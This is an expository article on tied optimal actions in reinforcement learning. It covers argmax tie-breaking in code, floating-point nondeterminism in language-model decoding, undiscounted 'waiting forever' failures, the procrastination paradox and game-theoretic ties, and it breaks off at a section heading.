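# Ties among optimal actions: what selects behaviour when a value function leaves the choice open

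## Value functions, optimal policies and ties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, an idealised decision-maker) can learn to act well from rewards. Much of it relies on value functions. A value function assigns to each situation the total reward an agent can expect to collect from then on, and the agent can use it to rank the available actions and take the best one. Often, though, several actions tie for best, and the value function does not determine which of them the agent takes. A *selection rule* is whatever determines that choice, such as a line of code, a random number, an accident of training or perhaps a further goal.

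### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s and a set of actions a available in each state. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in every state, while a stochastic policy may spread probability over several.

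Rewards arrive one step at a time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, turns the stream into a single number, the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The return is random when the transitions or the policy are random, so the usual objective is its mean.

The optimal value V*(s) is the greatest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. Q*(s, a) is the greatest expected return from s when the first action is a. Each determines the other, through what the field calls the Bellman optimality equations:

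Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summing over the next states s′

V*(s) = max Q*(s, a), over the actions a

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the value of the best action in it.

The "max" is the highest score, and the "argmax" is whatever achieves it. The optimal action set A*(s) is the argmax of Q*(s, a) over actions. It can contain more than one action, and a state where it does is a tie. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026), which studies a standard algorithm for computing Q*, therefore uses two notations. "Arg max" with a capital is the whole set, and "arg max" without one is the single action that a fixed tie-breaking rule selects from it. Less careful formulas write a single action where the definition gives only a set, which hides the tie-breaking.

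### Which policies are optimal

An optimal policy achieves V* from every state. Every finite problem with γ below 1 has at least one. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a deterministic policy that takes an action with the highest Q* in each state is optimal. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof that an optimal policy exists.

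In a finite discounted problem, a policy is optimal if and only if it puts all its probability on A*(s) in every state s. Müller and Cayci (2024) state this result for stochastic as well as deterministic policies in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Lee proves the deterministic case in a few lines, and extending the proof to stochastic policies takes only one more remark about averages.

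Suppose first that π is optimal. Its value in state s is V*(s), which equals the average of Q*(s, a) over the actions π might take, weighted by their probabilities. V*(s) is also the maximum of Q*(s, a) over all actions, and an average can equal the maximum only if every value with positive weight equals it. So π takes only actions in A*(s).

Now suppose that π only ever takes actions from A*(s). The weighted average of Q*(s, a) is then V*(s) in every state, which means that V* satisfies the equation for π's own value:

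V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

For γ below 1 this equation has exactly one solution. V* solves it, so V* is the value of π, and π is optimal.

All optimal policies therefore share the same V* and Q*. Because the optimality condition applies to each state separately, a policy that follows one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest is also optimal. The number of deterministic optimal policies is the product of the sizes of the optimal action sets across states. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the set of all optimal policies, including stochastic ones, is the convex hull of the deterministic optimal policies, so every optimal policy is a weighted average of deterministic ones.

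Müller and Cayci score a policy by its expected return averaged over possible starting states, so the equivalence with acting optimally in every state needs each state to have some chance of being the start. If the start is fixed, a policy can choose suboptimal actions in states it never reaches without lowering its expected return. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a weaker condition that still holds: a policy that obtains the optimal value from the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach.

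### A grid with a flower bed

An agent starts in the top-left cell of a 3×3 grid. Each turn it moves one cell up, down, left or right, and it cannot leave the grid. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9. The centre cell contains a flower bed, which the agent can walk over without reward or penalty.

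The quickest route takes four moves. Its reward comes with the fourth move and so undergoes three rounds of discounting, which makes the start worth 0.9³ = 0.729. These are the values of all the cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| **Middle** | 0.81 | 0.9 (flower bed) | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0.9 | 1 | goal |

In the top-middle cell, moving right or down leads to a cell worth 0.9, so both actions have Q* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving back left has Q* = 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. The optimal action set is therefore {right, down}, a tie. The same two actions tie at the start, in the middle-left cell and in the centre. The other four non-goal cells lie on the right or bottom edge, where only one move brings the agent closer to the goal.

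Four cells have two optimal moves each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic optimal policies. A stochastic policy can go right in each of these cells with any probability from 0 to 1 and still be optimal, so the set of all optimal policies is a four-dimensional cube with the 16 deterministic policies at its corners.

Those 16 policies produce only six paths, because a shortest path is two moves right and two moves down in some order. Four paths cross the flower bed and two keep to the edges of the grid. Policies that differ only in cells they never enter produce the same path. Each edge path comes from four policies, and each path through the flowers comes from two. So two thirds of the shortest paths cross the flower bed, but only half of the deterministic optimal policies do. Whether "most" optimal behaviour crosses the flowers depends on whether one counts paths or policies. All six paths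 are worth 0.729, so which one a trained agent takes depends on how it learned.

The ties in the grid hold at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, because the tied routes have the same length and give the same reward. Other ties depend on the discount factor. If an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, the options tie only at γ = 0.5. Below that the agent should take the 1, and above it the agent should wait. Feinberg and He (2026) describe the general pattern for finite problems in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The range of discount factors splits into finitely many open intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each one. The set changes only at isolated "irregular points" between the intervals. At each of these points, every policy that is optimal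 just to either side is also optimal, so the optimal policy cannot change as γ varies without passing through a tie.

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so every move ties at zero in the six cells that are not next to the goal. At γ = 1 delay does not reduce value, so every move in every cell has Q* = 1, including a step backwards. An agent could then move back and forth between the two top-left cells for ever, taking only actions from A*(s), and never collect the reward. The support condition fails at γ = 1 because it relies on the value equation having a single solution, and without discounting the equation can have many.

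### What equal value leaves out

Two optimal policies have the same expected return from every state. They need not have much else in common.

Tied optimal policies can visit different states. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe a policy by its visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted more. When rewards attach to states, a policy's value is found by multiplying each state's entry by its reward and adding the results. In the grid, a path over the flower bed enters the centre after two moves, so its entry for that cell is 0.9² = 0.81, while an edge path's entry is 0. The reward for the centre is also 0, so this difference does not affect the value. The same is true of differences in any other feature of the world to which the reward function assigns no number. The gardener may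 care a great deal which path the agent takes, but V* and Q* do not reflect that preference.

Optimal policies can also differ in risk. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use a small MDP in which one action leads to a certain return and another to a coin flip. At the discount factor of their simulation, 0.5, the sure option returns 2 and the gamble returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 2, so they tie, and always choosing either one is optimal. The standard deviation is 0 for the sure option and 2 for the gamble. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is also optimal, and returns 2 half of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time.

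Ties among optimal actions matter when predicting the full distribution of returns, not just the average. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) tried to extend the standard theory from expected returns to return distributions. They found that all optimal policies attain the same Q* but that there are, in general, many optimal return distributions, so the usual guarantee of convergence to a single answer no longer holds. The estimated means still converge, but the estimated distributions may keep moving among those that different optimal policies produce.

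A tie is always relative to an objective. Someone who needs 2 to pay the rent would not regard the sure payment and the gamble as equal, because the mean return is the wrong measure for that person. A tie also does not by itself establish that the agent is indifferent in the way a person can be. That is a question about minds and needs separate arguments.

### Near ties and duplicate actions

A very small change in reward can break an exact tie. Suppose that stepping into the flower bed now carries a penalty of 0.001. From the top-middle cell, a move down is worth 0.809 and a move right is still worth 0.81. Right is the only optimal action there, and by symmetry down is the only one in the middle-left cell. The start and centre cells still have ties, so four deterministic optimal policies remain. From the start, these policies follow only the two edge paths, which avoid the flower bed.

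The top-middle cell is now a near tie, a state in which the best actions differ in value by a small but non-zero amount. An agent that computes Q* perfectly can still tell these actions apart, but for an agent that estimates Q*, the size of the difference matters, and Lee's analysis gives a way to measure how much. The gap is the smallest difference, across all states with a non-optimal action, between the best value and the best value among the non-optimal actions. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap, an action with the highest estimate must be optimal, because the errors on a best action and a worse one are together too small to reverse their order. In the original grid the gap is 0.81 − 0.656, about 0.154, so errors below 0.077 are harmless. The small penalty reduces the gap to 0.001 and the tolerance to 0.0005. An agent whose estimates are good to two decimal places was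 certain to act optimally in the original grid, but may now walk over the flowers.

The theory of optimal policies does not carry over neatly to policies that are only nearly optimal. Leike's thesis points out that a policy whose value is within ε of the best at the start need not stay within ε later. If a situation has a one in a thousand chance of arising, a policy can throw away all the value available there and lose only a thousandth of that amount from its value at the start.

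Some ties are exact and have nothing at stake. If an agent has two buttons that both move it right, they have the same Q*, so they tie, and the choice between them doesn't change the probability of any consequence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a tie-breaking rule that handles such duplicates separately. The rule puts all possible distributions over outcomes in a fixed order and picks the earliest of those that maximise expected reward. If several policies lead to that distribution, it then picks the earliest policy. If an outcome in the grid is the whole path, the first step selects one of the six paths, and the second selects one of the two or four deterministic policies that trace it. If an outcome is only the time of arrival, all 16 policies have the same outcome, so the second step decides between trampling the flowers and walking round them, just as it would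 between two identical buttons.

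## How common exact ties are, and how argmax settles them

Two buttons that do the same thing are tied under any reward function over states. Actions with different consequences tie only by numerical coincidence, which has probability zero for an arbitrary reward function. Ties are still common in practice because the reward functions people write are far from arbitrary.

### Ties under arbitrary rewards

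When rewards attach to states, a policy's value is f·r, where f is its visit distribution and r is the vector of rewards. Two policies with different visit distributions f and f′ have equal value exactly when

(f − f′)·r = 0

In the grid, give every cell its own reward and compare the path along the top and right edges with the path along the left and bottom edges. They have equal value when

0.9(r_top-middle − r_middle-left) + 0.81(r_top-right − r_bottom-left) + 0.729(r_middle-right − r_bottom-middle) = 0

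Once five of these rewards are fixed, only one value of the sixth makes the paths equal. The solutions form a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space of all reward vectors. A hyperplane has no volume (technically, it has measure zero), just as a line has no area. Turner and colleagues use this fact to prove that if r comes from any continuous distribution, such as an independent uniform draw for each cell, the chance of a tie between two given visit distributions is 0. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many pairs to check, and combining finitely many sets of measure zero gives another set of measure zero. Almost every reward vector therefore has a single optimal visit distribution from each state, which is why researchers can often ignore ties when they prove theorems about power-seeking across many reward functions.

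Different optimal policies can share a single visit distribution. Suppose actions a and a′ are both optimal in state s for one of these typical reward vectors. Two optimal policies that differ only in that choice must then have the same visit distribution from s. Because the agent starts in s, any difference between the probabilities P(· | s, a) and P(· | s, a′) would change that distribution. The two actions must therefore lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, like the two buttons. If the reward can also depend on the action, even the buttons almost never tie, because their rewards will differ slightly.

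Ties are also rare across discount factors. Turner and colleagues credit Lippman with observing, in *On the set of optimal policies in discrete dynamic programming* (1968), that a fixed policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, each of degree at most the number of states. Two such ratios agree either at every γ, as those of the six grid paths do, or at only finitely many values of γ.

### Why designed rewards produce ties

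The measure-zero argument needs a continuous distribution, but a designer who writes 0 in most cells and 1 at the goal chooses from only a few values. Suppose a fair coin flip gives each of the six cells in the equation above a reward of 0 or 1. The two edge paths then have equal value only if all three differences are zero, which has probability 1/8. A tie would have probability 0 with continuous rewards, and it is certain in the original grid because all six rewards are 0.

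Symmetry also produces ties. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps "right" with "down" and leaves the rewards unchanged, so the two moves must tie at the start and the centre, the non-goal cells on that diagonal. The ties in the top-middle and middle-left cells arise instead because the reward doesn't depend on whether the path crosses the flower bed. The small penalty for stepping on the flowers therefore removed only those two ties, since it preserves the symmetry.

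Some problems have duplicate actions by construction. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) includes a test problem with four states and two actions, in which the next state does not depend on the action. The first action is the only optimal one in every state when the rewards are 0.75 and 0.10, but the two tie in every state when both rewards are 0.75. Language has looser duplicates, since several words or phrases can continue a sentence equally well. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how a language model's behaviour depends on its reward, gives this as a reason why the optimal action is often not unique.

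Sparse rewards also create ties during learning that the true values don't have. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each move, shifts one entry towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Dive into Deep Learning's *Temporal-Difference Learning* works through an example on a slippery grid, with a table that starts at zero and a reward only at the goal. All entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. That first success raises the entry for the move into the goal to 0.5. A later visit to the previous cell on the path raises an entry there to about 0.24, and value spreads backwards from the goal this way, one cell per visit.

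Before that first success, the tie-breaking rule determines every move the agent makes, apart from deliberate exploration. Suppose an agent on the flower-bed grid never explores and takes the first available top-scoring move in the order up, left, down, right. It moves down from the start, then back up, and repeats these two moves without ever finding the goal. The same agent reaches the goal in four moves if the order is right, down, left, up.

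### Continuous values, discontinuous choices

A deterministic policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, and V* is the maximum of finitely many such functions. V* therefore changes continuously with the rewards, though it can have kinks. The entries of a visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if each reward changes by at most ε, every policy's value, and therefore V*, changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9.

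The best action has no such protection. Small changes to the reward for entering the flower bed have these effects:

| Reward for entering the flower bed | V* at the start | Optimal moves in the top-middle cell | Optimal paths from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.729 | right | the 2 edge paths |
| 0 | 0.729 | right, down | all 6 shortest paths |
| +0.001 | 0.7299 | down | the 4 paths over the flowers |

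The last two columns would be the same with a reward of plus or minus one millionth, because only the sign of a small change settles the tie.

This is an instance of the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. If the quantity to be maximised varies continuously with some parameters, and the set of options is compact and also varies continuously, then the maximum varies continuously too. The set of maximisers has only a weaker property, upper hemicontinuity. For a fixed, finite set of actions, this means that an action that is optimal for every reward function in a convergent sequence is also optimal for the limit. But as *The Policy Cliff* points out, an action that is optimal for one reward function can become suboptimal after an arbitrarily small change, so the optimal set can suddenly shrink. This can happen only at a tie, because an action that is strictly best stays best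 if the change in reward is small enough.

### Tie-breaking rules in code

A program has to take one action, so an argmax function normally returns one index even when several entries share the maximum. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, it returns the first of those indices. The current versions of the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow do the same.

This convention has exceptions. The documentation for TensorFlow's version-1-compatible argmax doesn't guarantee which index it returns in a tie, and the equivalent function in MindSpore may return a later index on Ascend chips. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6 reported that argmax returned the last index for a tensor of four zeros. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this.

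Suppose that the agent on the grid knows the exact Q-values and that "right" comes before "down" in its list of actions. A first-index rule takes it along the top edge and down the right edge. A last-index rule takes it down the left edge and along the bottom, so a software upgrade that changes the rule could move the agent to the other side of the garden. Neither route crosses the flower bed in the centre, because the agent would have to move once right and once down to reach it, and under either rule its first two moves are in the same direction. The gardener might think the agent is taking care of the flowers, but its route comes from the order of the action list.

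Another common rule is to choose at random. The *Frozenlake benchmark* tutorial for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, includes code that picks at random among the actions with the highest Q-value. If the grid agent tosses a fair coin in each tied cell, it follows each edge path with probability 1/4, because it tosses twice and then has only one optimal move in each remaining cell. Each of the four paths over the flowers takes three tosses and has probability 1/8, so the agent crosses the flower bed half of the time. This matches the share of policies that cross it, not the share of paths, because tossing a coin in each tied cell is equivalent to drawing one of the 16 deterministic optimal policies at random.

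The coin need not be fair. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes only that each tied action is chosen with at least some fixed positive probability, independently in different states. If the agent goes right with probability p, it crosses the flower bed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for p = 0.9.

Policy iteration often uses a third rule, which is to keep the current action unless another is strictly better. The algorithm alternates between computing the value of its current policy and choosing, in each state, an action that is best according to those values. If it switches freely among ties, it can cycle for ever between equally good policies, and a program that stops only when the policy stops changing will never finish. Under the third rule, each change raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy can recur, and the algorithm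 must stop because there are finitely many policies. On the grid, it can stop at any of the 16 optimal policies. If the initial policy is optimal and goes through the flower bed, so does the final one.

### Rounding as a selection rule

Rounding can turn a near tie into an exact one. When the penalty for stepping on the flowers is 0.001, the two best moves in the top-middle cell have values 0.81 and 0.809. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, keeps 8 significant binary digits. Its numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart, so both values round to 0.80859375. An agent that rounds its Q-values to bfloat16 and breaks ties with a fair coin therefore crosses the flower bed half the time, as if there were no penalty.

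Rounding can also break an exact tie, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to that next number. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. If a program computes two equal action values in these two orders, the results differ and argmax selects the larger. The tied moves in the original grid stay exactly tied because their values come from the same multiplications in the same order.

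Researchers have measured the effect in language models. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. When two tokens tie for the highest logit, argmax has to choose between them just as it does between actions with tied Q-values, although equal logits don't show that the tokens are equally good.

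Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Compared with processing one token at a time, checking four guessed tokens at once, padding the input or running four prompts together changed the text within 128 tokens for 60% to 69% of 150 prompts. Repeating the one-token method changed nothing. Exact ties made up 1.5% of all positions but 39.2% of the positions where the texts first diverged. The gap between the top two logits was never above 0.375 at a first divergence, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a gap of 0.375 is only three steps in that range.

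Exact ties were even more prominent in *FACT* (2026), which compared two decoding methods on identical preceding text. In bfloat16 the methods disagreed at 128 of 12,800 positions, and about 92% of these were exact ties. In 32-bit arithmetic they agreed at all 52,224 positions tested. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, also found that precision mattered. Running sequences in batches of 32 instead of alone changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 steps in bfloat16, at 45 in float16, a finer 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit. They also trained a model to widen the gap between its top two logits. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128 but lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 35.9% to 33.1%.

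Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that this is not the cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives results identical to the last bit. He attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how the chip divides up its sums, so other users' requests help settle near ties.

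Horace He requested 1,000 greedy completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model and received 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

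Fixing the order of addition makes the choice repeatable, but the choice still depends on which order the programmer picked. When Khan and R made every pass the same width, the model produced the same text with or without guessed tokens on all 100 prompts. On 66 of them, the text still differed from the one-token-at-a-time reference.

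## Ties whose resolution changes the outcome

In a finite discounted problem, any rule that selects only actions in A*(s) achieves V*. That guarantee depends on a discount factor below 1 and on a single agent maximising a single number. Without those conditions, an agent can take an optimal action at every step and still do badly.

### Waiting for ever

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Collect" pays 1 and ends the episode, while "wait" pays 0 and leaves everything as it was. With γ = 1,

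Q*(collect) = 1

Q*(wait) = 0 + V* = 1

The actions tie because an agent that waits can still collect later. But an agent that waits at every step never collects and earns 0, the worst possible return, even though every action it takes is in the optimal set. Q*(wait) is the value of waiting once and then following an optimal policy, and always waiting is not an optimal policy.

A first-index rule earns 1 if "collect" comes first in the list of actions and 0 if "wait" does. A random rule that collects with a fixed probability p above 0 at each step has an expected return of 1, because the chance that it is still waiting after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. A discount factor of 0.9 removes the tie, since waiting is then worth only 0.9. A deadline also solves the problem, because the two actions tie only until the last step, when waiting is worth 0 and a greedy agent has to collect.

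*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) identifies the same problem in robot control. Temporal logic is a formal language for tasks such as "eventually reach the worksite" or "never hit a wall". In the paper's example, an agent can move to either of two states at any step and must eventually reach the second. Every action has Q = 1, yet a policy that always stays in the first state scores 0. The paper's remedy is a policy that achieves the best score in the fewest steps.

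The flaw also affects safety filters, programs that override a robot's action only when that action would make the task impossible. Each delay leaves the task possible, so the robot may delay forever without the filter intervening. The filter does guarantee completion under extra conditions, as So and colleagues prove. These conditions hold, for example, when every "eventually" in the task has a deadline.

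Language models are commonly trained without discounting. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that Q-learning may then fail to give an optimal policy even if it estimates Q* well. Policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, avoid this problem because they normally search among policies that give every action a positive probability. In the waiting example, every such policy earns 1.

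### Conserving and equalizing strategies

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage identified the missing condition in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) restates their result in the standard framework of probability theory. An action "conserves" V* if it belongs to the optimal action set, and a policy that takes only conserving actions is "thrifty". A policy is "equalizing" if the value it has yet to collect shrinks to zero over time. In a very wide class of problems, a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010, *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*).

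The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove this for non-negative rewards. The proof follows one quantity, the rewards collected so far plus the discounted V* of the current state. It starts at V*(s). Its mean stays constant as long as the agent takes conserving actions and drops when the agent takes any other. The shortfall of a policy π therefore has two parts:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = loss from non-conserving actions + lim γᵗ E[V*(s_t)]

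Here s_t is the state after t steps, E is the mean, and the limit is as t goes to infinity. An agent that waits forever loses 0 from the first term and 1 from the second.

If γ is below 1 and V* never exceeds some bound B, the second term is at most the limit of γᵗB, which is zero. Every policy is then equalizing, so any greedy policy is optimal. Discounting alone does not guarantee this if V* is unbounded. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the prize grows by a ninth whenever the agent waits. The growth cancels the discounting, so waiting and taking the prize tie at every step, and a greedy agent can again wait forever and earn nothing.

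### The procrastination paradox

A similar problem arises in agents that can rewrite their own code. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its successor will either press the button or have proved that a later one will. Either way the goal is met, so the agent does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

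In the waiting example, the belief behind the tie is true, since an agent that waits once can still collect later. The agent with the button falsely believes something stronger, that a successor *will* press it. It reaches this belief by assuming that whatever its successor can prove is true. If both use the same axioms, that assumption implies that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the assumption either.

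An agent that reasons from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot use this argument to justify doing nothing, so it falls back on its default action and presses the button. But it also cannot use the argument to justify harmless changes to its own code, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The first gives each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor, so an agent can trust only successors with weaker axioms than its own. An agent that starts seven levels up can then justify only seven rewrites, so it can put off pressing the button at most seven times. The second allows an endless chain of trust, but only for claims of the form "at every time, some checkable condition holds". "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, but a comparison of discounted rewards can if the rewards and discount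 factors are computable.

In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then every theory in the series has only "nonstandard" models, which are number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system it can be true that an agent presses the button at some step, even though none does at any ordinary step.

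The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a probabilistic version of the agents can also fail, but it isn't obvious how much these failures matter outside mathematics. One commenter notes that the argument needs an endless chain of successors, and that in a finite universe the button gets pressed. Another replies that people see at once that endless delay fails, even in the infinite case, so a theory that misses this has not captured how they reason.

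### Average reward and its refinements

Without discounting, total reward over an endless future is often infinite. A common alternative ranks policies by their gain, the average reward per step in the long run:

gain = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}], as T grows

Rewards that stop after a finite time do not affect gain. A stream of 10 followed by zeros has gain 0, as does a stream of all zeros. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) calls the criterion "underselective" and gives a two-state environment in which every fixed policy has a gain of −1. Jonsson (2017) likewise notes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that a decision maker may strongly prefer one stream to another with the same average.

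The bias of a policy is the total amount by which its rewards exceed its gain. It is 10 for the first stream and 0 for the second. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain, so bias breaks ties in gain.

In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) define a series of such tie-breakers. The first-order bias comes after gain and bias. It adds up the bias of every state the agent visits and reverses the sign. Among policies with the same gain and bias, this favours getting the reward sooner. Higher orders repeat the operation. A policy that remains optimal at every order is Blackwell optimal, or equivalently, optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every finite problem has at least one such policy.

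| Rewards | Gain | Bias | First-order bias | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 0, … | 0 | 10 | −20 | 10γ |
| 10, 0, 0, … | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Comparing biases eliminates the first row, so its 0 no longer counts when comparing the other two by first-order bias. In the waiting example, every policy has gain 0. Bias optimality rules out waiting for ever, and Blackwell optimality also rules out any finite wait.

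These refinements cannot break every tie. The six shortest paths across the flower-bed grid have equal value at every discount factor, so all of them are consistent with Blackwell optimality. To prefer the edge paths, the agent would need a separate goal, not just a stricter optimality criterion for the same reward.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of tie-breaking to language models. A model that gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise has no reason, at γ = 1, to prefer a short solution to an equally reliable long one. Let p be a policy's chance of success and L its average number of steps when it succeeds. For γ slightly below 1, its value is approximately

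p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Accuracy therefore comes first, and length decides between equally accurate policies, provided γ is close enough to 1. Suppose one policy always succeeds, taking 3 or 4 steps with equal probability, and another takes 2 steps but succeeds only 90% of the time. If success at step n is worth γⁿ⁻¹, the reliable policy has the higher value at γ = 0.95 (0.880 against 0.855) but the lower value at γ = 0.9 (0.770 against 0.810). In experiments on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens. Responses became substantially shorter on average, and accuracy matched that of undiscounted training.

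When the discount factor is very close to 1, rounding can restore a tie that discounting should have broken. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1,000, and an extra reward of 1 at the start raises this to 1,001. In bfloat16, both numbers round to 1,000.

Tie-breaking by bias is also hard when an agent has to learn the rewards from noisy data. In Boone and Tuynman's main example, one policy has a gain of 2 and an immediate reward of 3, and the other has a gain of 2 + θ and an immediate reward of 0. If θ is exactly 0, the first policy is better because its bias is higher, but the second is better for any positive θ, however small. No statistical test can establish that θ is exactly 0. Their algorithm treats policies as tied when the estimated difference between them is within a tolerance, which it gradually reduces. Its chance of recommending a wrong policy falls to zero, but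 it may never be able to certify its answer. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop after finite time with any chosen level of confidence only if a single policy satisfies the Bellman equations for both gain and bias.

### Ties between players

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If each expects the other to toss a fair coin, the two actions tie at 1/2 for both players. If both players toss coins to break the tie, they match half the time. They always match if both use a first-index rule on the same list of actions, and never match if one uses a first-index rule and the other a last-index rule.

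A single agent can follow one optimal policy in some states and another elsewhere without loss, but several players cannot safely combine parts of different optimal plans. Suppose it is optimal for two players to both choose left or both choose right. If the first player follows the left plan and the second follows the right plan, they receive no reward.

When players move in turn, how one player breaks ties can determine what the other's actions are worth. Suppose a proposer offers a responder some of ten coins, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder offered no coins gets nothing whether they accept or refuse. The proposer can keep all ten coins if the responder would accept that offer, but does best to offer one coin and keep nine if the responder would refuse it. The responder's values alone therefore don't predict the proposer's offer.

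*Self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a game where two players take turns removing pebbles from a heap. The number removed each turn must belong to a permitted set, and each player wants to collect as many pebbles as possible. Before play, each commits to a convention for ties. A friendly player picks the tied move that leaves the other with more pebbles, and an antagonistic player picks the one that leaves the other with fewer.

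Two players take turns removing 3 or 5 pebbles from a heap of 14. If both are friendly, they remove 3, 3, 5 and 3, so the first player ends with 8 pebbles and the second with 6. If both are antagonistic, the first player takes 5, the second takes 5, and the first takes 3, leaving one pebble in the heap. The first player still ends with 8, but the second ends with 5.

Bhagat and colleagues prove that with two permitted moves, a player who switches from friendly to antagonistic play against a friendly opponent never gains, though the opponent may lose. It follows that two friendly players never do worse than two antagonistic ones. They conjecture that this comparison also holds for larger sets of moves, and their numerical evidence supports it. The result about a single player switching does not hold for all larger sets, since a player can sometimes gain by becoming antagonistic when the permitted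 removals are 4, 5 and 9. The responder in the coin game can also gain by being antagonistic, because a proposer who knows that the responder refuses zero will offer one.

### Ties among several objectives

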